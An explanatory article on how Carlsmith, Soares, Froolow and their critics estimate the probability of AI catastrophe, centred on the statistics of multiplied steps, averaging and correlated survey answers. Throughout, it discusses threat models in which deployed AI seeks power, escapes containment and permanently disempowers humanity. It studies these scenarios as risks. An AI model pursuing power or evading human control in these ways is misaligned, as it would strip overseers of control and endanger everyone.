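# Conjunctive and disjunctive models in the criticism of Froolow's AI risk estimate

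## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe, and the first objections, 2016 to July 2022

In October 2022 Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), multiplied survey answers about six steps to an AI catastrophe and estimated the risk at about 1.6%. Critics replied that this method underestimates the risk because the steps are correlated and catastrophe can happen in more than one way.

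Conjunctive models of AI risk and the objections to them were older than Froolow's essay. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe happens only if every one of several steps happens, so the estimator multiplies the probabilities of the steps. In a disjunctive model, any one of several failures is enough to cause catastrophe. Someone who assigns a 50% probability to each of six independent events gets a risk of 1.6% from a conjunctive model and 98.4% from a disjunctive one.

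The arithmetic rests on conditional probability, the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. For two events, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and applying the same move again brings in a third event:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula does not require the events to be independent. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If the same causes favour both, so that B happens in 90% of the cases where A does, the chance of both is 45%, even though B's overall probability is still 50%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities in this second case misapplies the formula and gives little more than half the correct figure.

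### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known application of the rule to AI risk is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report covers only existential catastrophes that come from AI systems seeking power and happen by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures still open to humanity. Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

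| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
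| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. The two answers of 40% lower it the most; the other four multiply to about 32%. He put the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) at 40% largely because he found the comparison hard to judge. A developer might fail to make a perfectly safe system but still make one that behaves safely in the conditions it actually meets. He put disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, which he reckoned at about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of control over everything.

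He was unsure of the figures. Low-end inputs gave a product of about 1% and high-end inputs about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate steps.

Carlsmith also anticipated most of what critics would say. He noted that people may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps came true. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even if a step is false. For example, a laboratory might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. For that reason he called his estimate a lower bound, though he thought the missing scenarios would add only a percentage point or two. But he also warned that guessing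 the final answer directly can hide how many things it requires.

As a partial check, he redid the estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions and admitted he was already used to thinking in six steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already named this worry the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post of March 2016. He wrote that almost any event will look unlikely if you break it into stages, give each stage a probability, and multiply. His main example came from American politics.

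In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The figure is based on a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, according to a passage from Silver's article reproduced in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of technical ideas, lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the remaining two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put his chance at about 74%.

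Yudkowsky saw three faults in this kind of reasoning, the most important being a failure to condition far enough on the earlier stages. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates. He should have pictured a Trump who had already won in Iowa or New Hampshire and survived the winnowing, in a world where that sort of thing happens. People who know they should do this still fall short, because they adjust their estimates much less for an imagined surprise than for a real one.

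Another fault is to ignore alternative routes and treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. The last fault is to avoid probabilities near 100%. To match the market in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, and Yudkowsky remarked on how overconfident those figures would have sounded. If a forecaster won't go that high, enough stages will push any estimate towards zero, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

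Trump's win does not by itself refute a forecast of 2%, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence because it tests the later stages separately, though traders in March knew how Trump had passed the first four stages as well as that he had passed them. Silver came to think his forecast had been too low. Fortune (2016) reported that he had moved to 12 or 13% by early January, and in his post-mortem that May, quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he judged that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate at the start. Moving from 1.6% to 12.5% requires raising the probability at each of the six stages from 50% to 71%, so moderate changes at every stage multiply the final estimate by eight.

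Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death could one day live again. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not already collapsed. He had also looked for alternative routes and found none that added much; he put physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and simulating it, below 0.1%. He conceded more on the use of middling probabilities, since an early version of his model had so many entries for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He had since corrected it.

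The multiplication rule, a theorem of probability, supports Kaufman's defence. If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is exactly the probability that all the steps happen, however many there are. A low product can therefore mislead only if some input is too low or the outcome doesn't need all the steps. Calling this a fallacy is a strong claim, and Kaufman wanted more than two examples before anyone made it. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the total.

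That comparison may make the method look a little more reliable than it is, because a business can measure the rate at each step, while nobody has records of how often civilisations complete each step towards reviving frozen people.

A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's text made a similar objection. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that everything up to and including the freezing and storage would go well. If it did, there would presumably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, that would also improve most of the later odds. Most people can't revise some thirty probabilities for every such possibility. Kaufman agreed that this was a real weakness and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

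Listing alternative routes to an outcome can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the estimate too high. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 2%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An estimator who puts each at 5%, only three percentage points higher, gets about 40%. If the routes share a cause and so tend to occur together, the true chance is below 18%.

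People still make and contest the charge. After Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI. He considered five ways humanity could avoid this outcome, which were never building superintelligence (10%), alignment by default through ordinary training (70%), better alignment methods (70%), a shutdown after a near miss (60%) and the AI being unable to win (20%). He then multiplied the chances of each failing, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accused him of all three faults. In his defence, which Harms quotes, Bentham's Bulldog said that he had explicitly conditioned on the failure of the other stages and that errors are possible in both directions.

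The second 70% applies only to worlds where ordinary training has already failed, and alignment is probably hard in those worlds. Lowering that one answer to 40% doubles the total, to 5.2%. But Harms also gave an example that counts against pessimists. If someone assumes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, only because that figure sounds reasonable, the product implies a 63% chance of extinction.

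### Soares on multiplied steps and on survival

Soares had made this criticism of Carlsmith directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review to which Carlsmith replied line by line. Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the product of their probabilities tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lay between the two, close to their geometric mean, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

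The coincidence is weak evidence. Carlsmith's answers ranged from 40% to 95%, and six equal answers would have to be 61%, not 50%, to give his total. Soares's own numbers are better evidence. On Carlsmith's three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. On the six-step version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His estimate fell eight points when he split the question into more steps, and he took this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the problem himself. But the problem explains little of the disagreement, because eight points is a small part of the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, and the rest came from what the two men believed about AI.

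Soares thought that conditional probabilities should become extreme in later steps. If the first steps happen against a forecaster's expectations, some underlying force probably caused them and will probably cause the later ones too. Carlsmith partly agreed in his replies. He was considering a higher probability of disempowerment because of its correlation with trillion-dollar damage. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, and he denied that most of the risk lay in scenarios outside his six steps. He said some claims really are conjunctive, like a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Where a hidden factor drives several steps, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, he thought the forecaster should make that factor a separate step.

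Carlsmith had also reversed his argument to estimate the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and had got 95%. This did not persuade Soares, because in that version any one of several things going right was enough for safety. If each is given a probability of about 50%, the chance of safety comes to about 63 in 64 for six steps, or 7 in 8 for three. Soares wanted survival to be treated as the outcome with many requirements. In his sample argument, humanity needed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which were not his own estimates, the chance of survival comes to 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that the result depends on whether survival needs all three, since there is surely some chance of surviving with less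 than 20 years' warning.

On 27 July 2022 Soares set out a fuller argument of this type in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), posted under his forum name, So8res. He believed that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) would lead to ruin by default, with a probability above 90% within the lifetimes of people now living, and that humanity would have to hit a narrow target to survive. He was answering people who thought he saw catastrophe as the narrow target.

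In his sketch, survival requires three broad things to go well. First, the world's strategic situation has to allow a rescue. Some way of using early AGI to prevent disaster must exist, a leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have enough time, and governments must not get in the way. Second, technical alignment has to succeed. Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organisations that build AGI have to behave well. They must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

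If each of the three conditions has a 50% probability and they are independent, the probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and the probability of ruin is 87.5%. The 50% is illustrative, since Soares gave no figures for the separate conditions. If the three were equally likely and independent, his 90% for ruin would require each to have a probability below about 46%.

As with Carlsmith's estimate, the weak point is the assumption that the conditions are independent, but here ignoring correlation makes the estimate of ruin too high. If the three conditions always held or failed together, the chance of survival would be 50%. Soares himself asked whether he was committing the "dual fallacy", and agreed that the conditions are correlated through humanity's general competence. Survival is therefore more likely than the product suggests, and listing more conditions can't push its probability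 below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He thought that chance was small, and cited the American government's handling of COVID-19.

A made-up example shows how his reply works. Suppose survival requires three conditions, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each condition has a 90% chance of holding; otherwise, each has a 20% chance. The overall probability of each condition is then 27%, and multiplying the three together gives about a 2% chance of survival. The correct answer is 8%, nine-tenths of which comes from the case where humanity is competent. Accounting for correlation quadruples the chance of survival but still leaves the chance of ruin above 90%. So the correlation objection doesn't defeat Soares's conclusion, but it makes the argument depend entirely on a judgment about competence, for which the post offers a few examples and no estimate.

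Soares also left open whether each condition is required. He called his model a toy and allowed that some conditions trade off, so that a good enough technical solution might make up for poorly run organisations. He mentioned one way to avoid the alignment problem, copying human brains into software before anyone builds AGI, and he did not count deliberate misuse of AI.

Commenters criticized the post's omissions. One, RAB, named three other ways things could go well: a warning shot followed by a huge effort to avert disaster, a longer wait for AGI than MIRI expected, or slow growth in its abilities. RAB also complained that the post instructed newcomers without engaging informed critics. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that it was meant for people who knew MIRI was pessimistic but could not see why anyone called the case disjunctive.

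Another commenter, titotal, objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. An AI might do things its makers don't want without causing extinction. Bensinger answered that human intelligence is easy to surpass, because evolution never selected people for science. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed some 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He granted that this was a strong hint, but not proof, that science would go the same way. If humanity had a 30% chance of defeating a misaligned AI, the 87.5% risk of ruin in the example with three even chances would fall to about 61%.

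## Froolow's estimate of October 2022 and what it assumes

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for work that changed its estimates about AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance that, if someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential because it loses control of the AGI. An analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The estimates were Nick Beckstead's personal probabilities, which he described as fair betting odds, meaning that he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against.

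Froolow's best estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was about 1.6%. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy later listed Alex Bates, who wrote the essay, among the winners of its own 2023 AI Worldviews Contest.

Froolow came from health economics, where analysts routinely test how far a result depends on uncertain inputs. To find a model to test, Froolow searched the archives of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related forum, for any work that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each a probability. The search found eleven works: Carlsmith's report and ten reviews with their own probabilities for his six steps. Well-known works by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did not qualify because they contain no such numbers. Carlsmith's model also suited the judges, since Beckstead had written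 that he was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis and would probably change his mind if shown that its probabilities should be much higher or lower.

The essay therefore deals with parameter uncertainty (doubt about the numbers put into a model). Froolow left structural uncertainty (doubt about which steps a model should have and how they combine) for a second essay.

### The survey

Carlsmith's figures did not fit the contest's question. He had set a deadline of 2070 and included the chance that advanced AI would not be feasible by then. The Future Fund asked for the risk given that AGI exists, and only the risk from loss of control, excluding deliberate misuse. Froolow wrote a new survey that dropped Carlsmith's first step, removed the deadline and added a question about misuse, then posted it to LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of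 them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

Froolow averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n answers, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Froolow preferred it because 99% and 99.99% have almost the same effect on a simple mean, although their odds differ about a hundredfold.

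| Step, assuming AGI exists and the earlier steps happen | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real-world tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
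| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Overall risk, asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The misuse question lowers the estimate substantially. The other five averages for all respondents multiply to about 30%. Including the question is not a mistake, since the contest asked only about loss of control, but it means that some of the reduction comes from moving catastrophes into another category. The experts differed from the full group mainly on whether humanity could contain a misbehaving AGI. If the experts' average at that step were the full group's 57%, the product of their averages would fall from 29.6% to about 22%.

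*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* lists the survey's faults. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first. Ten expected AGI in 2070 or later, outside the contest's time frame. The survey didn't accept ranges, and some respondents said a single number misrepresented their view. Froolow also replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%, because neither extreme works in a geometric mean of odds. He left an answer of 99.9% unchanged, so it counted as more confident than 100%.

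### Drawing one answer per step

Froolow objected that the 18.7% came from multiplying six averages, which ignores how widely the answers behind them vary. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) had made the same objection to the usual treatment of the Drake equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. People usually enter one best guess for each factor and get a large number, which makes it puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens.

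Sandberg and colleagues' toy example has nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has about 100. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a computer draws each factor at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because some draws contain several very small factors. Sandberg and colleagues also drew at random from published estimates of the real factors. The mean result was 53 million civilisations, but the results still implied about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

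Froolow applied this method, called synthetic sampling, to the survey. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times.

Froolow explained the result with an example in which six draws of 60% multiply to about 5%. Changing one draw to 10% and another to 100% lowers the product to about 1.3%. A worker can make up for a bad Monday with a good Tuesday because output adds, but probabilities multiply and can't exceed 100%. Raising one draw from 60% to 100% therefore increases the product by only two-thirds, while lowering it to 10% cuts the product to a sixth.

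The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was about 1.6%, and their simple mean was 9.65%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and roughly 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow thought the share of worlds below 3% mattered most and concluded that our world's risk is more likely than not under that level.

Almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. When a commenter raised a similar point, Froolow replied that nearly everyone had also overlooked the effect of uncertainty in the Drake equation. That reply works only if the two problems have the same form, but the multiplication produces something different in each.

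### Which average answers the question

Synthetic sampling doesn't by itself lower the simple mean. When the six draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means:

E(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = E(p₁) × E(p₂) × … × E(p₆)

E is the simple mean, and each p is the answer drawn at one step. A commenter predicted this and asked Froolow to check it. Multiplying the simple means of the six sets of answers gave 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulations, a gap that chance could easily produce in 5,000 draws. Froolow could therefore have got that number without the simulation. The table's 18.7% is higher because Froolow had averaged each step's answers as odds, which gives more weight to people who are nearly certain.

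The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from taking the geometric mean of odds after multiplying the steps' probabilities instead of before. Suppose a model has two steps, and at each step half the respondents answer 10% and half answer 90%. The simple mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 50% for each step, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Synthetic sampling instead gives four equally likely products, 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their simple mean is still 25%, but their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%. With six such steps, the geometric mean of odds would be about a twentieth of the simple mean.

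The choice of average decided whether Froolow had a case for the largest prize, since 1.6% is below the 3% threshold and 9.65% is above even the 7% one. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the judging, argued for the simple mean. He at first thought Froolow had taken the geometric mean of probabilities, which makes the chances of heads and tails add up to less than 100%. Froolow explained that the essay averaged odds instead, which avoids that problem, and corrected its wording.

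Rheingans-Yoo then offered a better example. One coin is fair. Another lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. You win only if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the simple mean is 25%. A bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is therefore worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

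Another commenter found the same problem in Froolow's own results. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations. If 7.6% is the chance of living in such a world, the overall risk must be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, even if every other world is safe. This is higher than Froolow's estimate of 1.6%, so the estimate contradicts the simulated distribution.

Froolow borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours. The mean of 5 billion is then useless, and nobody should be surprised to find no other civilisations. A commenter replied that this reasoning works for numbers of civilisations but not for probabilities. If God's coin decides between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction, the overall chance of extinction is 18%, the mean of the two.

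The source of the method supports the commenter. The Drake equation gives a number of civilisations, and Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that this number is zero. Their formula takes the simple mean of the probability of an empty galaxy over all the possible numbers. In Froolow's model the product is already the probability of the event, so the corresponding calculation is the simple mean of the products, 9.65%.

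There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. One commenter pointed out that it had outperformed the simple mean of probabilities in two large comparisons, and another thought the survey was more like a set of forecasts than a set of coins with known biases. Rheingans-Yoo accepted the geometric mean for combining opinions about a single step, but held that anyone deciding how to bet should take the simple mean of the resulting distribution. The evidence from forecasting doesn't clearly favour 1.6% either, because each of the 5,000 products combines parts of different people's forecasts and is not a forecast that anybody made.

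Froolow had a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds but said that the shape of the distribution mattered far more than the choice of average. Froolow gave the example of a neighbourhood where a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells you that the risk is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. You should find out who did the wiring, because if it was Smith you should sell or rewire the house, and if it wasn't you can do almost nothing. On this view, funders should spend much more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, and especially on whether humanity could contain a hostile AGI.

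That argument is sound for houses because the builder has identified a fact that separates the safe ones from the dangerous ones, but the survey contains no such fact. A commenter compared two respondents who both answer 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with a 99% chance of survival in the first case and 1% in the second. Froolow's method treats them identically, although only the second believes there are high-risk and low-risk worlds. The spread in the simulations measures disagreement between respondents, so getting from "half the simulations are under 3%" to "we probably live in a low-risk world" requires a further argument. Rheingans-Yoo added that even a real spread would not show that safety work has little value, since the work might change which kind of world we end up in.

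### Independent events and independent answers

Froolow's questions were conditional, so one respondent's six answers multiply to that person's probability of catastrophe even if the events are correlated. Synthetic sampling separately assumes that answers are independent, meaning that a respondent's answer on one step doesn't help predict their answers on the others. In the example with two steps, suppose the people who answered 10% on the first step also answered 10% on the second, and the rest answered 90% on both. Each respondent's total is then either 1% or 81%, and the simple mean of the two is 41%. Randomly mixing the answers adds two combinations of 9% each that no respondent holds, which lowers the mean to 25%.

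Mixing also separates conditional answers from the expectations behind them. A respondent who expects alignment to be easy has to answer the later questions by imagining a world where that expectation was wrong, whereas one who expects it to be hard is describing the world they already foresee. Froolow's later questions assume the outcomes of the earlier ones, while the Drake equation's factors were intended to be independent. Sandberg and colleagues, who also treated their factors as uncorrelated, found that the two kinds of correlation they tested had only a modest effect. One later commenter considered treating the answers as independent a more serious fault than the choice of average, and would have multiplied each respondent's six answers, then combined the products with a geometric mean of odds.

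## The correlation objection and Froolow's checks, October 2022

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* had already listed this problem among its weaknesses, saying that synthetic sampling is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In its example, the best route to AGI might turn out to be copying human brains, in which case human values could come with the copy and alignment would be easy. A simulation's draw about alignment should then depend on its draw about the invention of AGI, but synthetic sampling draws the two separately. Froolow experimented with a fix and decided that the objection wasn't fatal, but that repairing the method needed a better statistician.

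The illustration is an odd choice because a correlation between invention and alignment couldn't have distorted the 1.6%. The survey asked when respondents expected AGI, but all six steps that Froolow sampled took its invention as given. Correlations among the answers about those six steps could have distorted the estimate, and a commenter used two imaginary forecasters to show why this matters.

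### Aida and Bjorn

Aida puts each of the six steps at 10%, and Bjorn puts each at 99%. Her total is one in a million and his is about 94%. Someone who trusts them equally and takes the mean of the totals gets 47%. The commenter described this as believing that either Aida is right or Bjorn is. Mixing their answers at each step instead amounts to believing that each of them is probably right about two to four of the steps.

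The whole gap between the commenter's two figures, 47% and 0.4%, comes from the choice of average. The first is the simple mean of the two original totals and the second is their geometric mean of odds, so neither involves mixing the two sets of answers. The commenter attributed the gap to taking a geometric mean or splitting the question into stages. Isolating the effect of assuming independence requires keeping the same average. If a computer mixes the answers at random, the simple mean falls from 47% to 0.545⁶, or about 2.6%, because the mean answer at every step is 54.5%.

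A standard formula explains the fall:

E(X × Y) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who answer above the average on one step tend to do so on the other. Synthetic sampling sets it to zero, which gives 0.545 × 0.545, or 29.7%, for the first two steps. Aida is 44.5 percentage points below the mean on both steps and Bjorn is 44.5 above it on both, so the covariance is actually 0.445 × 0.445, or 19.8%, and adding it gives the correct figure of 49.5%. After four more steps, the correct figure is still 47%, while synthetic sampling gives 2.6%.

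The commenter also argued that if Bjorn turns out to be wrong about the first step, we should trust him less on the rest. By the same reasoning, we should trust him more if the step happens, since he thought it nearly certain and Aida thought it unlikely. Someone who began by trusting them equally should then give Bjorn about 91% of the weight, which raises the probability of the second step from 54.5% to about 91%. Mixing keeps the weights equal throughout, however poorly one of them has predicted the earlier steps.

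The geometric mean of odds, which Froolow preferred, shows little of the effect of correlation. In this example, mixing lowers it from 0.4% to about 0.1%, while it divides the simple mean by 18. A geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. The mean of a sum is the same whether or not the parts are correlated, so mixing would not change a geometric mean of probabilities at all. Small odds are almost equal to small probabilities, so the geometric mean of odds changes noticeably only when some people's totals are high, as Bjorn's is.

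### Correlations in the survey

Froolow called the correlation objection "unquestionably the strongest argument" against applying the method to AI risk, but knew of no strong theoretical case that any particular steps in Carlsmith's model are closely correlated. Soares's argument that one underlying force would probably drive several of the steps comes fairly close to such a case.

Froolow then posted a matrix of the correlations between every pair of questions, highlighting the statistically significant ones. There were more of these than chance would produce, and most involved the alignment question. Positive correlations outnumbered negative ones, which Froolow accepted as some evidence that respondents were optimistic or pessimistic in general. Froolow still thought independence was a reasonable assumption, since the results would probably hold despite correlations of this size.

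The commenter found the matrix reassuring, but asked how much of the variation a single underlying dimension would explain if the answers were converted to log odds. That would have been a better test, because six questions make 15 pairs and weak correlations add up. Suppose every answer is either 30% or 90%, and that the more pessimistic half of respondents answer 90% about 72% of the time, while the other half do so about 28% of the time. The correlation between any two steps is then only 0.2, below the usual threshold for significance in a sample of 42 people (about 0.3). Yet multiplying each respondent's six answers together and averaging the results gives 8.3%, compared with 4.7% if the answers were independent.

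Another commenter wasn't convinced by the matrix and said Froolow should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, since the method multiplies them. On an ordinary scale 1% and 10% are close together, but replacing one with the other changes the product tenfold. Logarithms are the right scale for judging how many simulated worlds have a very low risk, while the simple mean depends on the ordinary covariance.

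The same commenter complained that a few optimists had too much influence, and pointed out that two of the three lowest numbers in a table of Carlsmith's reviewers came from one person. Froolow replied that the table was a different dataset from the survey, and then counted the survey's low answers. Five respondents gave one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. Froolow had expected roughly one person with two low answers, and so saw some optimism bias, but thought it too weak to change the conclusion.

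The count of low answers is more damaging than Froolow allowed. Five people gave 14 of the 19. If the 19 had fallen at random among the 42 respondents, about 16 people would have given at least one, and even one person with three or more would have been surprising. Instead, ten people gave at least one, and three of them gave three or more. Synthetic sampling spreads these answers more widely. About 24% of respondents gave a low answer among their six, but roughly 38% of the simulated totals contain one. A single answer below 10% keeps the whole product below 10%, so mixing answers from different respondents increases the share of low-risk worlds, the result Froolow cared about most.

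### Keeping each respondent's answers together

Another commenter proposed a more direct check. If the answers were independent, multiplying one person's six answers would give the same distribution as multiplying answers from six different people. Froolow could therefore multiply each respondent's own answers and compare the results with those from mixing respondents.

| How the six answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
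|---|---|---|
| Each drawn from a random respondent | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| All from the same respondent | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Froolow concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%. An error of that size was neither obviously negligible nor obviously large enough to invalidate the approach, but Froolow suspected it wouldn't matter much when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude.

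For the size of the effect, 50% is about right, or a little high. Mixing the answers lowers the geometric mean of odds by 30% and the simple mean by 44%. Whether that matters depends on which average is used. Without mixing, the geometric mean of odds is 2.3%, still under the Future Fund's 3% threshold, so Froolow's claim holds by that measure. The simple mean rises from well below the Future Fund's central estimate of 15% to 17.3%, slightly above it. Since the simple mean is the better guide to betting odds, the survey gives the Future Fund no reason to lower its estimate. Froolow had claimed that the true risk was almost an order of magnitude below what most experts believed, and mixing the answers and taking the geometric mean of odds are together enough to turn 17.3% into 1.6%.

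Critics disagreed about whether the assumption of independence or the geometric mean of odds was the worse problem. In October 2023 Jaime Sevilla, commenting on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), called the assumption of independence the "core problem" and defended the geometric mean of odds. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, agreed and regretted that the original discussion had spent so much time on averages. In Froolow's numbers, however, the choice of average has the larger effect. Switching to the simple mean multiplies the mixed estimate by six, while keeping each person's answers together multiplies it by 1.4 or 1.8, depending on the average.

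These ratios are rough because some respondents left questions blank. Froolow noted that the two methods wouldn't match exactly even without correlation, and in another thread suggested that the blanks explained the difference between 1.6% and 2.3%. If the spreadsheet multiplied only the answers a person gave, each blank counted as 100% and made that person's total too high. Repeating the comparison with only the people who answered all six questions would show how much of the difference is due to correlation.

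There is a much larger discrepancy, unrelated to mixing, between two ways of getting each respondent's total from the survey. Multiplying each person's six answers gives an average of 2.3%. Asking people directly gave 23.2%, averaged the same way, which is ten times as high. Froolow had described the responses as quite consistent, but was comparing the 23.2% with 18.7%, which is the product of the group's average answers rather than an average of individual totals.

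Part of the gap may come from data cleaning. Froolow replaced direct answers of 0% with 1%, but multiplying several low answers can produce a total of one in a million, and a geometric mean gives such totals a lot of weight. The rest of the gap suggests that many people's answers to the steps are inconsistent with their overall estimate, perhaps because they didn't fully condition on the earlier steps, and keeping each person's answers together can't correct that.

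### When correlation belongs in the estimate

The commenter who proposed the comparison did not assume that the unmixed figure was right. Whether it is depends on why the answers are correlated.

Suppose Bjorn gives high answers because he expects AI to become far more capable than people. This single belief makes alignment look harder, damage more likely and containment less feasible. If he is right, he will probably be right about several steps together, and the estimate should include that correlation. Combining his answer on alignment with Aida's answer on containment would produce a scenario that neither of them believes in.

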